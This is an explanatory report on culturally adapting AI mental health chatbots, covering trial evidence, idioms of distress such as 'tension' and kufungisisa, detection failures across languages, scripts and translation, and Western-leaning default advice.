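# Cultural adaptation of AI mental health tools across regions

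## What AI mental health tools are and where they have been tested

AI mental health tools are computer programs that offer emotional support or psychological exercises through conversation, usually by text on a phone. Some deliver a course of therapy in short daily sessions, and others answer whatever a person types, at any hour. Companies and universities in rich, English-speaking countries designed many of the best-known ones, but people use them almost everywhere, often in places with very few clinicians. Cultural adaptation means systematically changing a tool's language, content, goals or delivery to fit the people who will use it.

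### Scripts, language models and general assistants

A scripted chatbot follows a decision tree that its developers wrote beforehand, so a clinician can check every line before any user sees it. The user picks a reply or types a short one, and the program moves to the next branch. Woebot, from the US company Woebot Labs, worked this way when researchers tested it in 2017, although at a few points it interpreted free text to choose the next branch.

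A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and composes a new reply each time, so nobody can check all its replies in advance. Some developers build mental health tools on language models. For example, researchers at Dartmouth College in the United States made Therabot by further training a language model on therapy conversations their team wrote. Many people instead discuss their troubles with a general-purpose assistant like OpenAI's ChatGPT.

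*From promise to practice* (El Hajj, Nsouli and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in mental health care in the Middle East and North Africa, describes the choice between scripted chatbots and generative ones such as ChatGPT as a trade-off between flexibility and control. A local team can translate a script line by line and remove anything that seems out of place, but the chatbot will still mishandle phrases its writers did not foresee. ChatGPT will reply in dozens of languages without anyone having adapted it or checked what it tells people in most of them.

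Most of the trial evidence concerns scripted chatbots. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, a meta-analysis, notes that earlier reviews found promising effects on distress, but that most of the chatbots they covered used predefined responses. Those results may not apply to the general assistants that many people now use.

### Cognitive behavioural therapy, and one early trial

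Most mental health chatbots draw on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured talking therapy that works on habits of thought and behaviour. It is based on the idea that how people interpret events affects how they feel and act, and that they can learn to notice and change those interpretations. A student who fails an exam may think "I fail at everything", feel hopeless and stop going to class, which makes failing again more likely. A CBT therapist would help the student write the thought down, see that it is exaggerated, look for evidence for and against it, and then try a change, such as going to one class and noting what happens. Because sessions follow a plan and include homework, CBT is easier to turn into software than a therapy that depends on an open-ended relationship. Much of the change CBT aims for is in the individual, so it suits some problems better than others.

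Woebot taught ideas from cognitive behavior therapy through short videos and word games, asked users about their mood and followed up on their goals. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) reports a trial with 70 people aged 18 to 28 from a US university community. The researchers randomly assigned 34 of them to use Woebot for two weeks and 36 to receive a link to a government e-book on depression in college students. Afterwards, the average score on the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression scale that runs from 0 to 27, was 11.1 in the Woebot group and 13.7 in the e-book group.

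Researchers usually convert such a gap into an effect size, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. About 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. In this trial the standard deviation of the starting scores was between five and seven points, so a gap of two and a half points is a little under half a standard deviation, and Fitzpatrick and colleagues report 0.44. For anxiety they report 0.14, with no significant difference between the groups. An effect size depends on what the comparison group received, and an e-book is a weak comparison. The difference in dropout also matters, as 31% of the e-book group dropped out, against 9% of the Woebot group.

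Of the 58 participants whose background the trial describes, 79% were white. Psychologists call such samples WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). Most psychology research relies on them, as does most of the data used to train AI systems. The result of 0.44 may also hold for a market trader in Lagos or a garment worker in Dhaka, but the trial can't establish this.

### Where clinicians are scarce

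The World Health Organization (WHO) surveys health ministries every few years about their mental health services. WHO's *Mental Health Atlas 2024* (2025) has workforce figures from 132 countries, collected between July 2024 and March 2025.

| WHO region | Countries reporting | Specialised mental health workers per 100,000 people (median country) |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 33 | 2.2 |
| South-East Asia | 7 | 4.0 |
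| Eastern Mediterranean | 19 | 4.7 |
| Western Pacific | 18 | 14.1 |
| Americas | 28 | 22.2 |
| Europe | 27 | 80.4 |

The African figure amounts to one worker for every 45,000 people. The median is 1.1 workers per 100,000 people in low-income countries, 2.4 in lower-middle-income countries and 67.2 in high-income countries. A typical low-income country has one psychiatrist per million people.

These numbers are rough because the survey left out non-specialists such as primary care staff, and WHO warns that ministries may under-count private workers. The regions are also broad, with the Americas including both the United States and Haiti. Still, under-counting is unlikely to explain a 36-fold gap between Africa and Europe. Talking therapy in particular is hard to find. None of the 36 lower-middle-income countries that answered reported that more than three quarters of their primary care centres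 offered psychological treatment.

In a national study of Lebanon that El Hajj and colleagues cite, nearly a third of children and adolescents screened positive for a psychiatric disorder, and only 5% of those had sought professional help. Cost and a lack of services were the main obstacles.

### How many people turn to a chatbot

How many people use these tools is much less certain. The widest recent survey comes from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which regularly asks people around the world about AI. In its *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, 67% of respondents used AI for emotional support at least monthly, 43% weekly and 15% daily. The survey had about 6,000 respondents across 70 countries, an average of fewer than 90 per country. All of them answered through an AI-enabled interface, which will tend to miss people with poor connections or no interest in AI. Although CIP calls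 its sample globally representative, the 67% probably describes keen internet users in many countries better than it describes the population of any one country.

Figures for single countries have similar problems. Pinandhita (2026) reports in *Indonesia Gen-Zers turn to AI for mental health support* that six in ten young Indonesians surveyed had confided in AI about personal issues. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider*, a policy brief, cites a survey on a Chinese social platform in which nearly half of young respondents had discussed their mental health with a chatbot. According to the brief, however, "robust epidemiological data" do not yet exist.

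In the United States, estimates of how many people use chatbots for mental health support vary widely. A weighted national survey, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, found that 19.2% of adolescents and young adults had ever used a chatbot for mental health advice. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* collects other American results, from 5% of students in early 2024 to 49% of adults with a past or present mental health condition, and cites a review whose estimates for AI users in general run from 3% to 70%. The surveys differ in date, sample and wording, and "emotional support" covers much more than "mental health advice". The gap between CIP's 67% and the American 19% therefore doesn't show that the rest of the world relies on chatbots three times as much.

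Among studies of lower-income countries, the one with the soundest sampling covers children. UNICEF Innocenti (2026), the research office of the UN children's agency, examined AI use among children and parents in ten countries, including Pakistan, Jordan, Brazil, Colombia and Mexico. UNICEF describes the data as nationally representative household surveys of about 1,000 children in each country, all of them internet users. UNICEF's *Skills for an AI world* says that less is known about children's use of AI for emotional support in low- and middle-income countries than in rich ones, and that research then forthcoming suggested such use was "not insignificant". None of these sources gives a representative figure for adults in a lower-income country. Chatbot support looks common among young internet users in several lower-income countries, but the surveys provide little information about other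 groups.

### Where the studies come from

*From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) presents the first large-scale cross-cultural study of language models for emotional support. It had 4,641 participants from seven countries, all Western: the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Spain, Italy and the Netherlands. Even among these countries, adoption ranged from 20% to 59%, and people in the English-speaking countries viewed the tools more favourably than people in continental Europe did.

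*AI-Powered Mental Health Chatbots in Africa* (Lebese and Tsibolane, 2026) provides the most direct count of where these tools have been tested. It reviews 52 empirical studies found through a search of three databases in October 2025. Nearly three quarters of the studies came from Asia, Europe or North America, and one came from Africa. Only about a quarter involved explicit cultural adaptation, and most of the chatbots worked only in English.

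Lebese and Tsibolane conclude that Western contexts dominate the field. Their own tally complicates this, because Asia is one of the three well-studied continents and much of it is not Western. One of their examples of good practice is mindline.sg, a platform in English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil from Singapore, which is rich and non-Western. A study there can help designers understand non-Western users, but those users have good clinics and fast connections, so the findings may be of little help in rural Laos. "Global North" mainly refers to wealth and is not the same as "Western", though people often treat the two as synonyms. Its opposite, the Global South, loosely means the lower-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. A tool can therefore move between rich and poor countries without reaching a different culture, or reach a different culture in a country of similar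 wealth.

The review's percentages are also uncertain. The search in Scopus, one of the three databases, required at least one term such as "cultural adaptation", "low resource", "Africa" or "global South". It could miss a trial in Vietnam whose abstract mentioned only Vietnam, and it favoured papers that discuss adaptation, so the true share of chatbot studies with any adaptation may well be below a quarter. The finding about Africa is more reliable, because the search included "Africa" as a term and still found only one study. Lebese and Tsibolane provide their list of the 52 only on request, which makes the counts hard to check. At least one of their examples is doubtful. They say a project with Quechua-speaking adolescents in Peru demonstrated the value of designing with users, but the title of the paper they cite describes a protocol for a study of Peruvian adolescents living with HIV.

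They also excluded fully scripted bots. This leaves out much of the field's adaptation work, including STARS, a scripted WHO chatbot tested in Jordan. The distinction is also hard to apply, since Woebot, which uses a decision tree with language processing at a few points, is a borderline case.

Research on AI mental health tools appears almost as scarce in the Arab world as in Africa. El Hajj and colleagues searched three databases for AI and mental health together with the Middle East and North Africa and found 98 records. The same search without the regional terms returned around 7,000.

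### What adaptation changes

Culture is the set of meanings, habits and expectations that a group shares. Its boundaries rarely match national borders, and it varies within a country by language, religion, class and generation, and between cities and villages. A chatbot that uses Brazilian Portuguese does not necessarily suit everyone in Brazil. For example, some groups of young Afro-Brazilians explain distress in terms of racism and historical trauma more than diagnosis.

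Surface adaptation changes what users can see, such as language, names, pictures and the food in an example. Deep adaptation changes the underlying explanations, values and goals. For example, a CBT exercise might feature Emily, who feels guilty for turning down her mother's request and learns to put her own needs first. Renaming her Amina, translating the text and redrawing the pictures would only be surface adaptation. For a deep adaptation, designers would consider whether putting herself first is the right goal for Amina, and might have her look for a way to meet her mother's needs without exhausting herself. In the studies that Lebese and Tsibolane reviewed, most of the tools that offered several languages were only translated. A Thai chatbot for older adults went further, drawing on Buddhist principles and traditional idioms.

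Some critics object even to deep adaptation because it takes a Western therapy as given and asks how to make it fit. In the opinion article *Reimagining digital mental health literacy from the Global South*, Joseph (2025), a researcher in India, argues that the problem is whose knowledge counts. Psychiatry usually defines digital mental health literacy as an individual's ability to use digital tools and find information in a dominant language. Under that definition, a community that understands suffering through ancestors, land or God looks illiterate. Joseph says the definition then directs funding, because it determines which groups seem "reachable" and which kinds of healing receive institutional support. He proposes that communities create the tools and set the measures of success, with less reliance on standard questionnaires such as the PHQ-9.

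The argument about definitions is serious and does not depend on trial data. The empirical claims are weaker. Joseph writes that a Ugandan radio drama did more for help-seeking than imported English videos, but gives no source. He cites two papers for a claim about WhatsApp mental health campaigns in India, but one is about WhatsApp addiction and the other is about a support group for the wives of people with alcohol use disorder. If every community measures success in its own terms, as he proposes, it also becomes very hard to say whether a tool works better in one place than in another.

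Joseph also warns his own side against tokenism and appropriating local traditions, which points to a disagreement found throughout the subject. One worry is that a tool will ignore culture. For example, Lebese and Tsibolane describe someone who expresses distress in an isiZulu or Kiswahili idiom and gets an irrelevant or even harmful reply.

A culturally adapted tool may also stereotype its users. Lebese and Tsibolane hypothesize that, across Africa, chatbots built around values such as *ubuntu*, a southern African ethic of mutual dependence, will earn more trust and engagement. They may be right, but a woman in Nairobi who is worn out by her relatives' demands may not want a chatbot that praises community. The more a developer tailors replies to a user's presumed culture, the more a wrong guess matters, and a person's country or language is weak evidence for that guess.

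## How distress is worded and why systems miss it

A chatbot can respond well to distress only if its software recognises it, and recognition can fail at several points. In an invented example, a garment worker in Dhaka types "Onek tension, matha betha, ghum hoy na", which means roughly "A lot of tension, headache, can't sleep". She uses a local idiom, describes physical symptoms, puts an English word into a Bengali sentence and types the Bengali in Roman letters. Some systems would then translate the message into English, which could lose more of its meaning. The system then classifies the message as ordinary stress, possible depression or an emergency, and its reply depends on that classification.

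Developers of a scripted chatbot can look up which keywords or menu options such a message would trigger, but they have to test a language model to find out how reliably it interprets one correctly. Some developers add a classifier, a program that sorts messages into categories, to catch emergencies.

### Idioms of distress

An idiom of distress is a shared local way of expressing suffering that may not match any psychiatric diagnosis. People use the same idiom for anything from a brief upset to a severe illness, and it often includes an idea of what caused the distress.

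The Bengali phrase *manoshik chaap* means mental pressure. *Tension and Other Idioms of Distress Among Slum Dwelling Young Men* (Wahid, Sarker and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 60 men aged 18 to 29 in a Dhaka slum. One 20-year-old said that when he was under *manoshik chaap* he went to the tea shop and smoked two or three cigarettes. He had scored 24 out of 36 on a distress questionnaire, and in Bangladesh a score above 11 may indicate a disorder, yet his description could pass for an ordinary bad day. The phrase also implies an outside cause, such as a debt or a family quarrel, while "depression" names a condition in the person and leaves the cause open. A University of Toronto news article, *U of T-led project explores use of AI*, describes economic, social and spiritual meanings that are lost when a language model reduces the phrase to "anxiety" or "depression". The project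 is for community mental health workers in Bangladesh.

The most common idiom among the men was the English word "tension". They used it for mild worry that motivates a person, for brooding accompanied by bodily complaints, and for a state of finding no pleasure in anything and having thoughts of suicide. The garment worker could mean any of these by "tension", so a chatbot would have to ask her more.

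A developer who translates "depression" correctly into Bengali may still end up with a question that few rural users understand. Weaver, Tofail and Karasz (2026), in *Tension, depression, and culture among women in rural Bangladesh*, interviewed 60 women who had all scored at least 10 on the PHQ-9, and only one had heard of *bishonnota*, the Bengali term for clinical depression. (A score of 10 may not mean the same in rural Bangladesh as in the United States.) The women talked about tension and traced it to poverty and to their position in the family, and more than 90% of them had an outstanding loan. Selim (2010), in *Cultural Dimensions of Depression in Bangladesh*, had already found that hardly anyone in two other villages recognised *bishonnota*, although an earlier survey there had used it. When Selim described a case of depression to the villagers, they called it *chinta rog*, or "worry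 illness".

*Kufungisisa*, a Shona word from Zimbabwe, means "thinking too much". According to *"Thinking a Lot" Among the Khwe of South Africa*, Patel, Simunyu and Gwanzura were among the first to describe it in academic work, as both a symptom of emotional illness and an explanation for it. Someone who says that *kufungisisa* made her ill is explaining her illness, which the word "depression" does not do. A CBT exercise that asks her to examine her thoughts could sound like more of what made her ill. The American Psychiatric Association includes *kufungisisa* in its diagnostic manual, the DSM-5. More than 130 studies from around the world mention "thinking too much", but few were designed to study it systematically, so the shared English phrase is weak evidence that people in different places mean the same thing.

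Luganda, a major language of Uganda, has two idioms for distress that differ in severity. *Okweraliikirira and Okwenyamira*, a study of people living with HIV in the Rakai district, describes *okwenyamira* as deep or many thoughts. Participants considered it more severe than *okweraliikirira*, and some thought that one developed into the other. A 23-year-old used *okwenyamira* for what she felt when her husband, who did not have HIV, insulted and mistreated her. A system that recorded both words as "depression" would lose the difference in severity and the fact that her distress came partly from her husband's behaviour.

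### Bodily complaints

The garment worker's headache and sleeplessness could come from depression, overwork or an ordinary illness. Weaver and colleagues quote a woman who described tension as a racing heart, an aching chest, restlessness and being unable to sleep. The villagers in Selim's study also reported bodily symptoms, and mentioned sadness when the conversation went further. A chatbot that looks only for words like "sad" or "hopeless" could miss such people, but one that asks a follow-up question might identify them.

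Clinic patients differ in similar ways. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (Sakai, An and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison in which 60% of Malaysian Chinese patients with depression presented with bodily symptoms, against 13% of white Australian patients. The usual explanation is that people can seek help for a bodily complaint without others calling them mentally ill.

Sakai and colleagues tested whether language models reproduce this pattern. They asked five models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and four small open ones, to play a person with depression from Japan, China, India, the United States, Canada or Australia and pick that person's symptoms from a list of 14, five of them bodily. With English prompts, the results matched the clinical findings in only 3 of 30 settings, and the models mostly ranked the symptoms the same way whatever the country. Prompts in Japanese, Chinese and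 Hindi brought the choices closer to the clinical pattern in half of the settings, but GPT-4o's choices moved further from it.

A model could do well on the test by stereotyping, for example by assigning aches to every Indian patient and despair to every Canadian one. The test also measured what models associate with a nationality, whereas a chatbot can use a particular person's message. The results suggest that adding "the user is Indian" to a prompt is a poor fix, since naming the country made little difference.

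It would also be a mistake to read every bodily complaint as hidden depression. Chest pain, for example, can be a symptom of heart disease. Some of the women in rural Bangladesh went without food so their children could eat, and one had calcium and iron deficiencies that she could not afford to treat.

### Counting what a system misses

To test a classifier, researchers compare its labels with labels from people. Recall is the share of true cases that the system finds. Precision is the share of the system's alarms that are correct. F1 combines the two in one number between 0 and 1:

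F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a service detects 90% of English messages that signal suicidal intent but only 70% of those in Luganda. For every 100 such messages in each language, it would miss 10 in English and 30 in Luganda.

A system can have a higher F1 score and still miss more people in distress. Suppose the system with 90% recall flags 300 messages to find its 90 true cases. Its precision is 30% and its F1 is 0.45. The other system flags 100 messages, of which 70 are true cases, so its precision is 70% and its F1 is 0.70, but it misses 20 more people. The first system's 210 false alarms would do little harm if each one only led a chatbot to ask a gentle follow-up question, but they would take up a lot of staff time if a nurse had to phone every person.

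Many studies also average F1 over several categories, which can make a useless system look better than it is. Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, tested models on calls to Lebanon's national suicide prevention helpline. One model classified no calls as high-risk, so it missed every caller in danger, but its average F1 was still 0.41.

### Dialect, mixed languages and spelling

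People in distress rarely write or speak the standard language of textbooks and news sites. Wahid and colleagues note that Bangladeshis of all social classes use English words in Bengali sentences. Callers to the Lebanese helpline speak Levantine Arabic, which differs from Modern Standard Arabic in the informal speech people use in a crisis. Ma and colleagues used speech recognition software adapted to the dialect but did not measure how many words it got wrong. Callers also cry, break off and talk over the operator, and any error in the transcript carries into the later steps.

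Spelling also matters, because many South Asians type their languages in Roman letters, often with improvised spellings. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) studied WhatsApp messages that pregnant women, mothers and caregivers had sent to an Indian maternal health organisation. They found that 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu messages were in Roman letters. They asked eight models, including GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, to sort 3,153 messages into emergencies, non-emergencies and messages with too little information to tell.

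When users typed in their language's own script, most models did about as well as in English or slightly better. When users typed in Roman letters, the leading models' average F1 dropped by 1 to 8 points out of 100, and the gap reached 24 points for Nepali. People might write about different problems in different scripts, so the researchers also translated 453 English health prompts into each language in both scripts. The gap still averaged 5.4 points.

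GPT-4o sorted the romanised messages better when it first rewrote them in the language's own script. Its F1 rose from 75.9 to 80.1, and the F1 of Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from 70.5 to 78.0. Both models then scored about as well as they did on messages in native script.

Script made much less difference to the recognition of emergencies. Four of the best models recognized 68% of them in English, 67% in native scripts and 65% in Roman letters, so they missed about a third. When questions were in Roman letters rather than native scripts, the models were more likely to ask for more information and less likely to label a real emergency as a non-emergency. That is arguably the safer error, if the system then asks a question. The questions were about pregnancy and newborn babies, and a word like "tension" may be harder to classify than a report of bleeding.

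### Translation into English and back

Researchers built most of the early systems for detecting distress on English posts from Reddit and Twitter. In *Diverse perspectives, divergent models* (2024), Abdelkadir, Zhang and colleagues tested depression detection on Twitter across cultures. Raihan, Puspo and colleagues cite that study in *Large Language Models for Mental Health* (2026) as evidence that models built on English datasets fail in other cultural settings. The study tested an earlier generation of systems, but data in other languages is still scarce, and machine translation is an inexpensive way to fill the gap.

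Raihan and colleagues measured how much translation impairs the detection of mental distress. They collected eight datasets of social media and blog posts in Arabic, Bengali, Spanish, Portuguese, Russian and Thai, in which earlier researchers had marked signs of depression or suicidal thoughts. Seven language models labelled the original posts. A translation model from Meta then translated every post into English and back, and the seven models labelled the results. The table shows F1 scores for four of the models before and after translation. The prompts asked the models to reason step by step and pay attention to emotional cues.

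| Model | Portuguese | Spanish | Arabic (depression) | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 → 0.87 | 0.84 → 0.77 | 0.95 → 0.88 | 0.86 → 0.79 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.95 → 0.89 | 0.79 → 0.73 | 0.95 → 0.89 | 0.91 → 0.85 |
| R1 (14B, open) | 0.82 → 0.67 | 0.76 → 0.61 | 0.87 → 0.72 | 0.64 → 0.60 |
| Ministral (8B, open) | 0.51 → 0.33 | 0.21 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.32 | 0.43 → 0.29 |

The small open models' performance often dropped much more than that of GPT-4o and Claude. Ministral was poor at Spanish from the start and useless after the round-trip translation.

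Raihan and colleagues write that scores fell more sharply for Spanish and Arabic than for Portuguese, Russian and Bengali, but their tables do not support this. With step-by-step prompts, GPT-4o lost 0.07 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 0.06 on each of the eight datasets. The researchers also write that translation slightly improved Claude's score for Bengali, from 0.84 to 0.85, but their table lists 0.91 for the original posts, so the score fell.

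The losses in F1 are strangely even. On the paper's measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 means identical, the Portuguese posts scored 0.86 after the round trip and the Spanish posts only 0.36. If lost meaning caused the drop in F1, Spanish should have dropped much further than Portuguese. Eight datasets of different sizes, in six languages, would also normally vary more than this. Until someone repeats the test, it supports the general claim that round-trip translation lowers scores, especially for small models, but not a ranking of languages. The paper also reports F1 without recall, so readers cannot calculate how many more people at risk a system would miss.

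A chatbot that relies on translation translates the user's message once, into English, and then translates its own reply back into the user's language. The evidence on how well models can read translated messages is fairly encouraging. Ma and colleagues translated the Lebanese transcripts into English and trained models on both versions to recognise high-risk calls, in which the operator had recorded suicidal thoughts with a method, an intention or a plan. The best English model found 16 of the 18 high-risk calls in the test set and raised 6 false alarms, while the best Arabic model found 12 and raised 3.

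With only 18 calls, that difference could easily be chance. The two results also come from different models. Meta's general-purpose Llama found 10 of the 18 calls in Arabic and 16 in English, while AceGPT, a model built for Arabic, found 12 in either language. Translation may therefore help mainly when a model is weak in the original language. Training helped AceGPT more than translation did, since the model had found none of the 18 calls in Arabic before training.

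In both languages, the best average F1 was lower for milder suicidal thoughts, such as a wish to be dead, than for more severe ones. Ma and colleagues suggest that callers speak directly about a method or plan but express milder thoughts in words that also describe general distress. An idiom like "tension", which people use for both, makes the milder thoughts even harder to detect.

Translating replies is a bigger problem than translating users' messages. Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, tested four open models on Covid-19 texts in 30 languages. Translation out of English was consistently worse than translation into it, and quality dropped sharply for Luganda and for Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia. A service built on such models could understand a Luganda speaker in Kampala fairly well and then send her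 garbled advice.

They also had 100 crisis scenarios translated into 29 languages, and compared how people and a small Llama 3.2 model rated their urgency. People's ratings were consistent across languages, but the model's labels for a single scenario ranged from "Not Urgent" to "Critical". Llama 3.2 officially supports only eight languages, so the result is better evidence about cheap models than about the best ones. However, cheap open models are often what a charity or public hospital can afford, and they can run on the organisation's own computers without sending sensitive messages to an outside company.

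### Where strong models do well

Strong general models detect distress well in several languages other than English. On the original posts that Raihan and colleagues used, GPT-4o's F1 with step-by-step prompts ranged from 0.84 to 0.95. Seven of the datasets had a published result from an earlier system, and GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched or beat it on six. Khullar and colleagues found little or no drop in performance for Indian languages written in their own scripts. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with much stronger models, which probably do better still.

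These scores have limits. Experts labelled the posts in only four of Raihan's eight datasets, so a high score on the others may partly reflect agreement with non-experts. A public post about suicide may also be more explicit than a first message to a chatbot. All the languages in the two studies have many millions of speakers and a good deal of text online, unlike some of the languages people use to describe distress.

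### African languages

Developers often train language models on large collections of web text, and African languages have very unequal shares of it. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives figures for one widely used collection, mC4, in tokens (words or pieces of words). Swahili has about a billion, Hausa 200 million, Igbo 90 million and isiXhosa 60 million, while Luganda and Nigerian Pidgin have none. Models also learn from other sources, so they may still handle some Luganda, but they have had far less of it to learn from.

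The broadest recent test covers harmful requests rather than distress. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfriGuard*, wrote about 2,000 safe and unsafe prompts for each of ten African languages, including Shona, Swahili, Hausa and isiZulu. They tested general models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others, along with guardrail models, which classify requests as safe or unsafe. The guardrail models did worse than the general ones, and nearly half of them had an F1 score of about 0.53 or lower on this fairly simple task.

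Azime and colleagues also found that models often failed to answer harmful requests properly, without refusing them, because the models' language skills were inadequate. Such a failure may do no damage when the request is for a weapon, but it would leave someone in crisis without help.

The prompts are an imperfect guide to how people talk. A language model wrote them in English, Google's software translated them, and native speakers corrected the results. Idioms like *kufungisisa* could easily be missing from material that starts out in English. Still, the researchers used the data to train small guardrail models that performed about as well as models up to 30 times larger, so a good local dataset can partly make up for a small budget.

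*Benchmarking Sociolinguistic Diversity in Swahili NLP* (2025) pairs people's written answers in Swahili about their own distress with their scores on an anxiety questionnaire. One person who scored near the top of the scale wrote about the cost of treatment and not knowing what illness the doctor would diagnose. Out of context, this could look like a practical question about healthcare.

In *Finetuning Large Language Models for Automated Depression Screening in Nigerian Pidgin English*, Olufadewa, Adesina and colleagues (2026) trained models to screen for depression in conversational Pidgin and concluded from a pilot study that this is feasible. Their screening is based on the PHQ-9, so it adapts the wording more than the underlying concept of depression.

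### Training on helpline calls in Uganda

A project at Butabika, Uganda's national psychiatric hospital in Kampala, tries to learn how people word distress from those who phone for help. The hospital launched what it calls an AI call centre in August 2025 with Makerere University in Kampala and Mirembe, a psychiatric hospital in Tanzania (Butabika Hospital, 2025). Uganda has 100 psychiatrists, about one for every 450,000 people, and they are concentrated in the capital and regional referral hospitals (Kyotalengerire, 2026, *Uganda gets 100 psychiatrists, but more are needed*).

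Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende, who heads Makerere's AI lab, says in The Guardian's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* (2026) that callers are unlikely to say "suicidal" or "depression", partly because some of these words do not exist in local languages. Her team removes identifying details from the recordings, then uses AI to find out how speakers of Swahili, Luganda and other languages describe particular disorders. Later, a model could flag recorded calls that suggest depression or a risk of suicide, so that staff can pass them on or phone the caller back. The team eventually wants a chatbot that offers therapy in local languages, perhaps by text message for people without smartphones.

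This approach avoids several of the losses described above because it starts with the words people in distress use in their own languages, not an English list of symptoms. But neither the hospital nor The Guardian gives figures for recall or false alarms, and as of January 2026 the therapy chatbot was still only hoped for.

The training data will also depend on who phones and who labels the calls. Some callers only want to know the opening hours. The rest have already decided that a psychiatric hospital can help them, and they may describe their trouble in more medical terms than someone who complains of *okwenyamira* to a neighbour. In Lebanon, operators filled in a standard suicide-risk questionnaire during each call, which gave the researchers labels for training, but they could match only 545 of 987 transcripts to a service record. Butabika will need similar labels in each language, from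 staff who can tell whether a caller who mentions "many thoughts" is using a figure of speech or may be at risk.

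## How local norms change what counts as good advice

A chatbot can interpret a message correctly and still give advice that its user cannot act on. Much everyday psychological advice is to set boundaries, confront a parent or leave an unhappy home. This suits people who can make such decisions alone and manage without their family's money and goodwill. Where relatives pool their income and look after anyone who falls ill, someone who breaks with a parent can lose both financial support and care.

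A norm is a shared expectation about behaviour, such as consulting elders before a decision. Some people follow a norm because they believe in it, some reject it, and others follow it only because the consequences of refusing would be too severe. Advice that suits a woman who wants her elders' blessing may be wrong for a cousin in the same village who obeys them out of fear.

### Advice for an independent individual

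For *The Typing Cure*, Song, Pendse and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 people in ten countries who had used language models, most often ChatGPT, for mental health support. Some found that the advice did not fit their culture. Jiho (all names are pseudonyms), a 23-year-old in South Korea, said that using ChatGPT was like talking to "a person in California", helpful but poor at reflecting his culture. Aditi, who lives in India, said the advice she got about her family would not have worked because it didn't account for how her family differed from a Western one. Farah, who is partly Iranian and lives in Switzerland, got a suggestion to try a Western kind of meditation, but the only meditation she knew was prayer.

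Umar, in Nigeria, complained that ChatGPT recommended therapists, whereas a Nigerian would first tell him to pray. He added that Nigeria doesn't really have therapists. A chatbot that suggested prayer would respect the local norm, but Umar would still have no accessible service if prayer was not enough.

These interviews show that the mismatch happens, but they don't show how often. Song and colleagues recruited partly through online forums about chatbots, and several interviewees worked in technology. Companies have also since replaced the models the interviewees used.

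In a more recent study, *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave the same ten personal dilemmas about family, marriage, work and health to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two other language models rated every reply from 1 (advice strongly favours the group) to 5 (advice strongly favours the individual). Replies to English messages that named no country averaged 4.23.

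Jeripity Venkata also compared the replies with national averages from the World Values Survey, a large international survey of beliefs. The advice was more individualist than local values by 0.76 points on average, and by 1.85 points for Nigeria. This comparison is unreliable. Several national averages are exactly 1.00 or 5.00, the ends of the scale, which would require everyone in the country to have given the same extreme answer. India's value for the dilemma about a wife's career is 2.08 in the text and 1.00 in the appendix. The raw score of 4.23 doesn't depend on the survey, so it is better evidence that the models' default advice favours the individual, but it doesn't measure whether users wanted different advice.

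### One message and two defensible replies

In one of these dilemmas, an imagined student is in the second year of a degree their parents chose. The student hates it, is failing, feels suffocated every day and has seriously pursued a different passion for years. The parents spent their savings and took out loans to pay for the degree. They say leaving would devastate them and humiliate the family in the community. The student asks what to do.

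Any good reply would begin with questions about how bad things are, including whether the student has thought of suicide. After that, a competent counsellor could respond in either of two ways.

A reply that favors independence treats the career as the student's own choice. It acknowledges the guilt and points out that the parents' sacrifice does not oblige the student to finish a degree that is making them ill. It might use CBT to examine a thought such as "I am destroying my family". Then it would help the student plan how to tell the parents calmly and firmly, and how to pay the rent if the parents stop helping.

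A family reply treats the degree as a shared problem for the student and the parents. It asks what the parents fear most, which might be the debt, poverty in old age or what the neighbours will say. It might suggest that the student first talk to an aunt or teacher whom the parents respect and who could raise the subject with them. The student could also bring the parents a plan, such as moving to a related course that leads to a job sooner. The student may still leave the degree, but with less damage to the relationship.

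Which reply is better depends on the student's circumstances. The independence reply would be reckless for a student who has nowhere else to live, and the family reply would waste the time of one who has been pleading with the parents for two years. The message doesn't mention whether the parents have ever changed their minds, or whether the student has any other income or is afraid of them. Knowing the student's country would not supply these facts, since a student in Ohio may depend entirely on her parents and one in Lagos may already earn her own living.

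A chatbot could ask the student, "What happened the last time you disagreed with your parents about something important?" The answer would be more informative than any guess based on nationality. It might also reveal violence, in which case a plan to persuade the parents could put the student in danger.

### Families that decide together

Some of the best evidence on how families take part in health decisions comes from Latin America. *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* (Peters, Espinoza et al., 2026) describes eight workshops held in 2024 with 108 people in Peru, Argentina and Latin American communities in the United Kingdom. Eleven of them attended a pilot, which the analysis excludes. Groups looked at simple drawings of people talking and invented a story about health for each, so that participants could use their own experiences without revealing anything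 private. Later they talked to a chatbot, built on an old OpenAI model, that played a character from their story.

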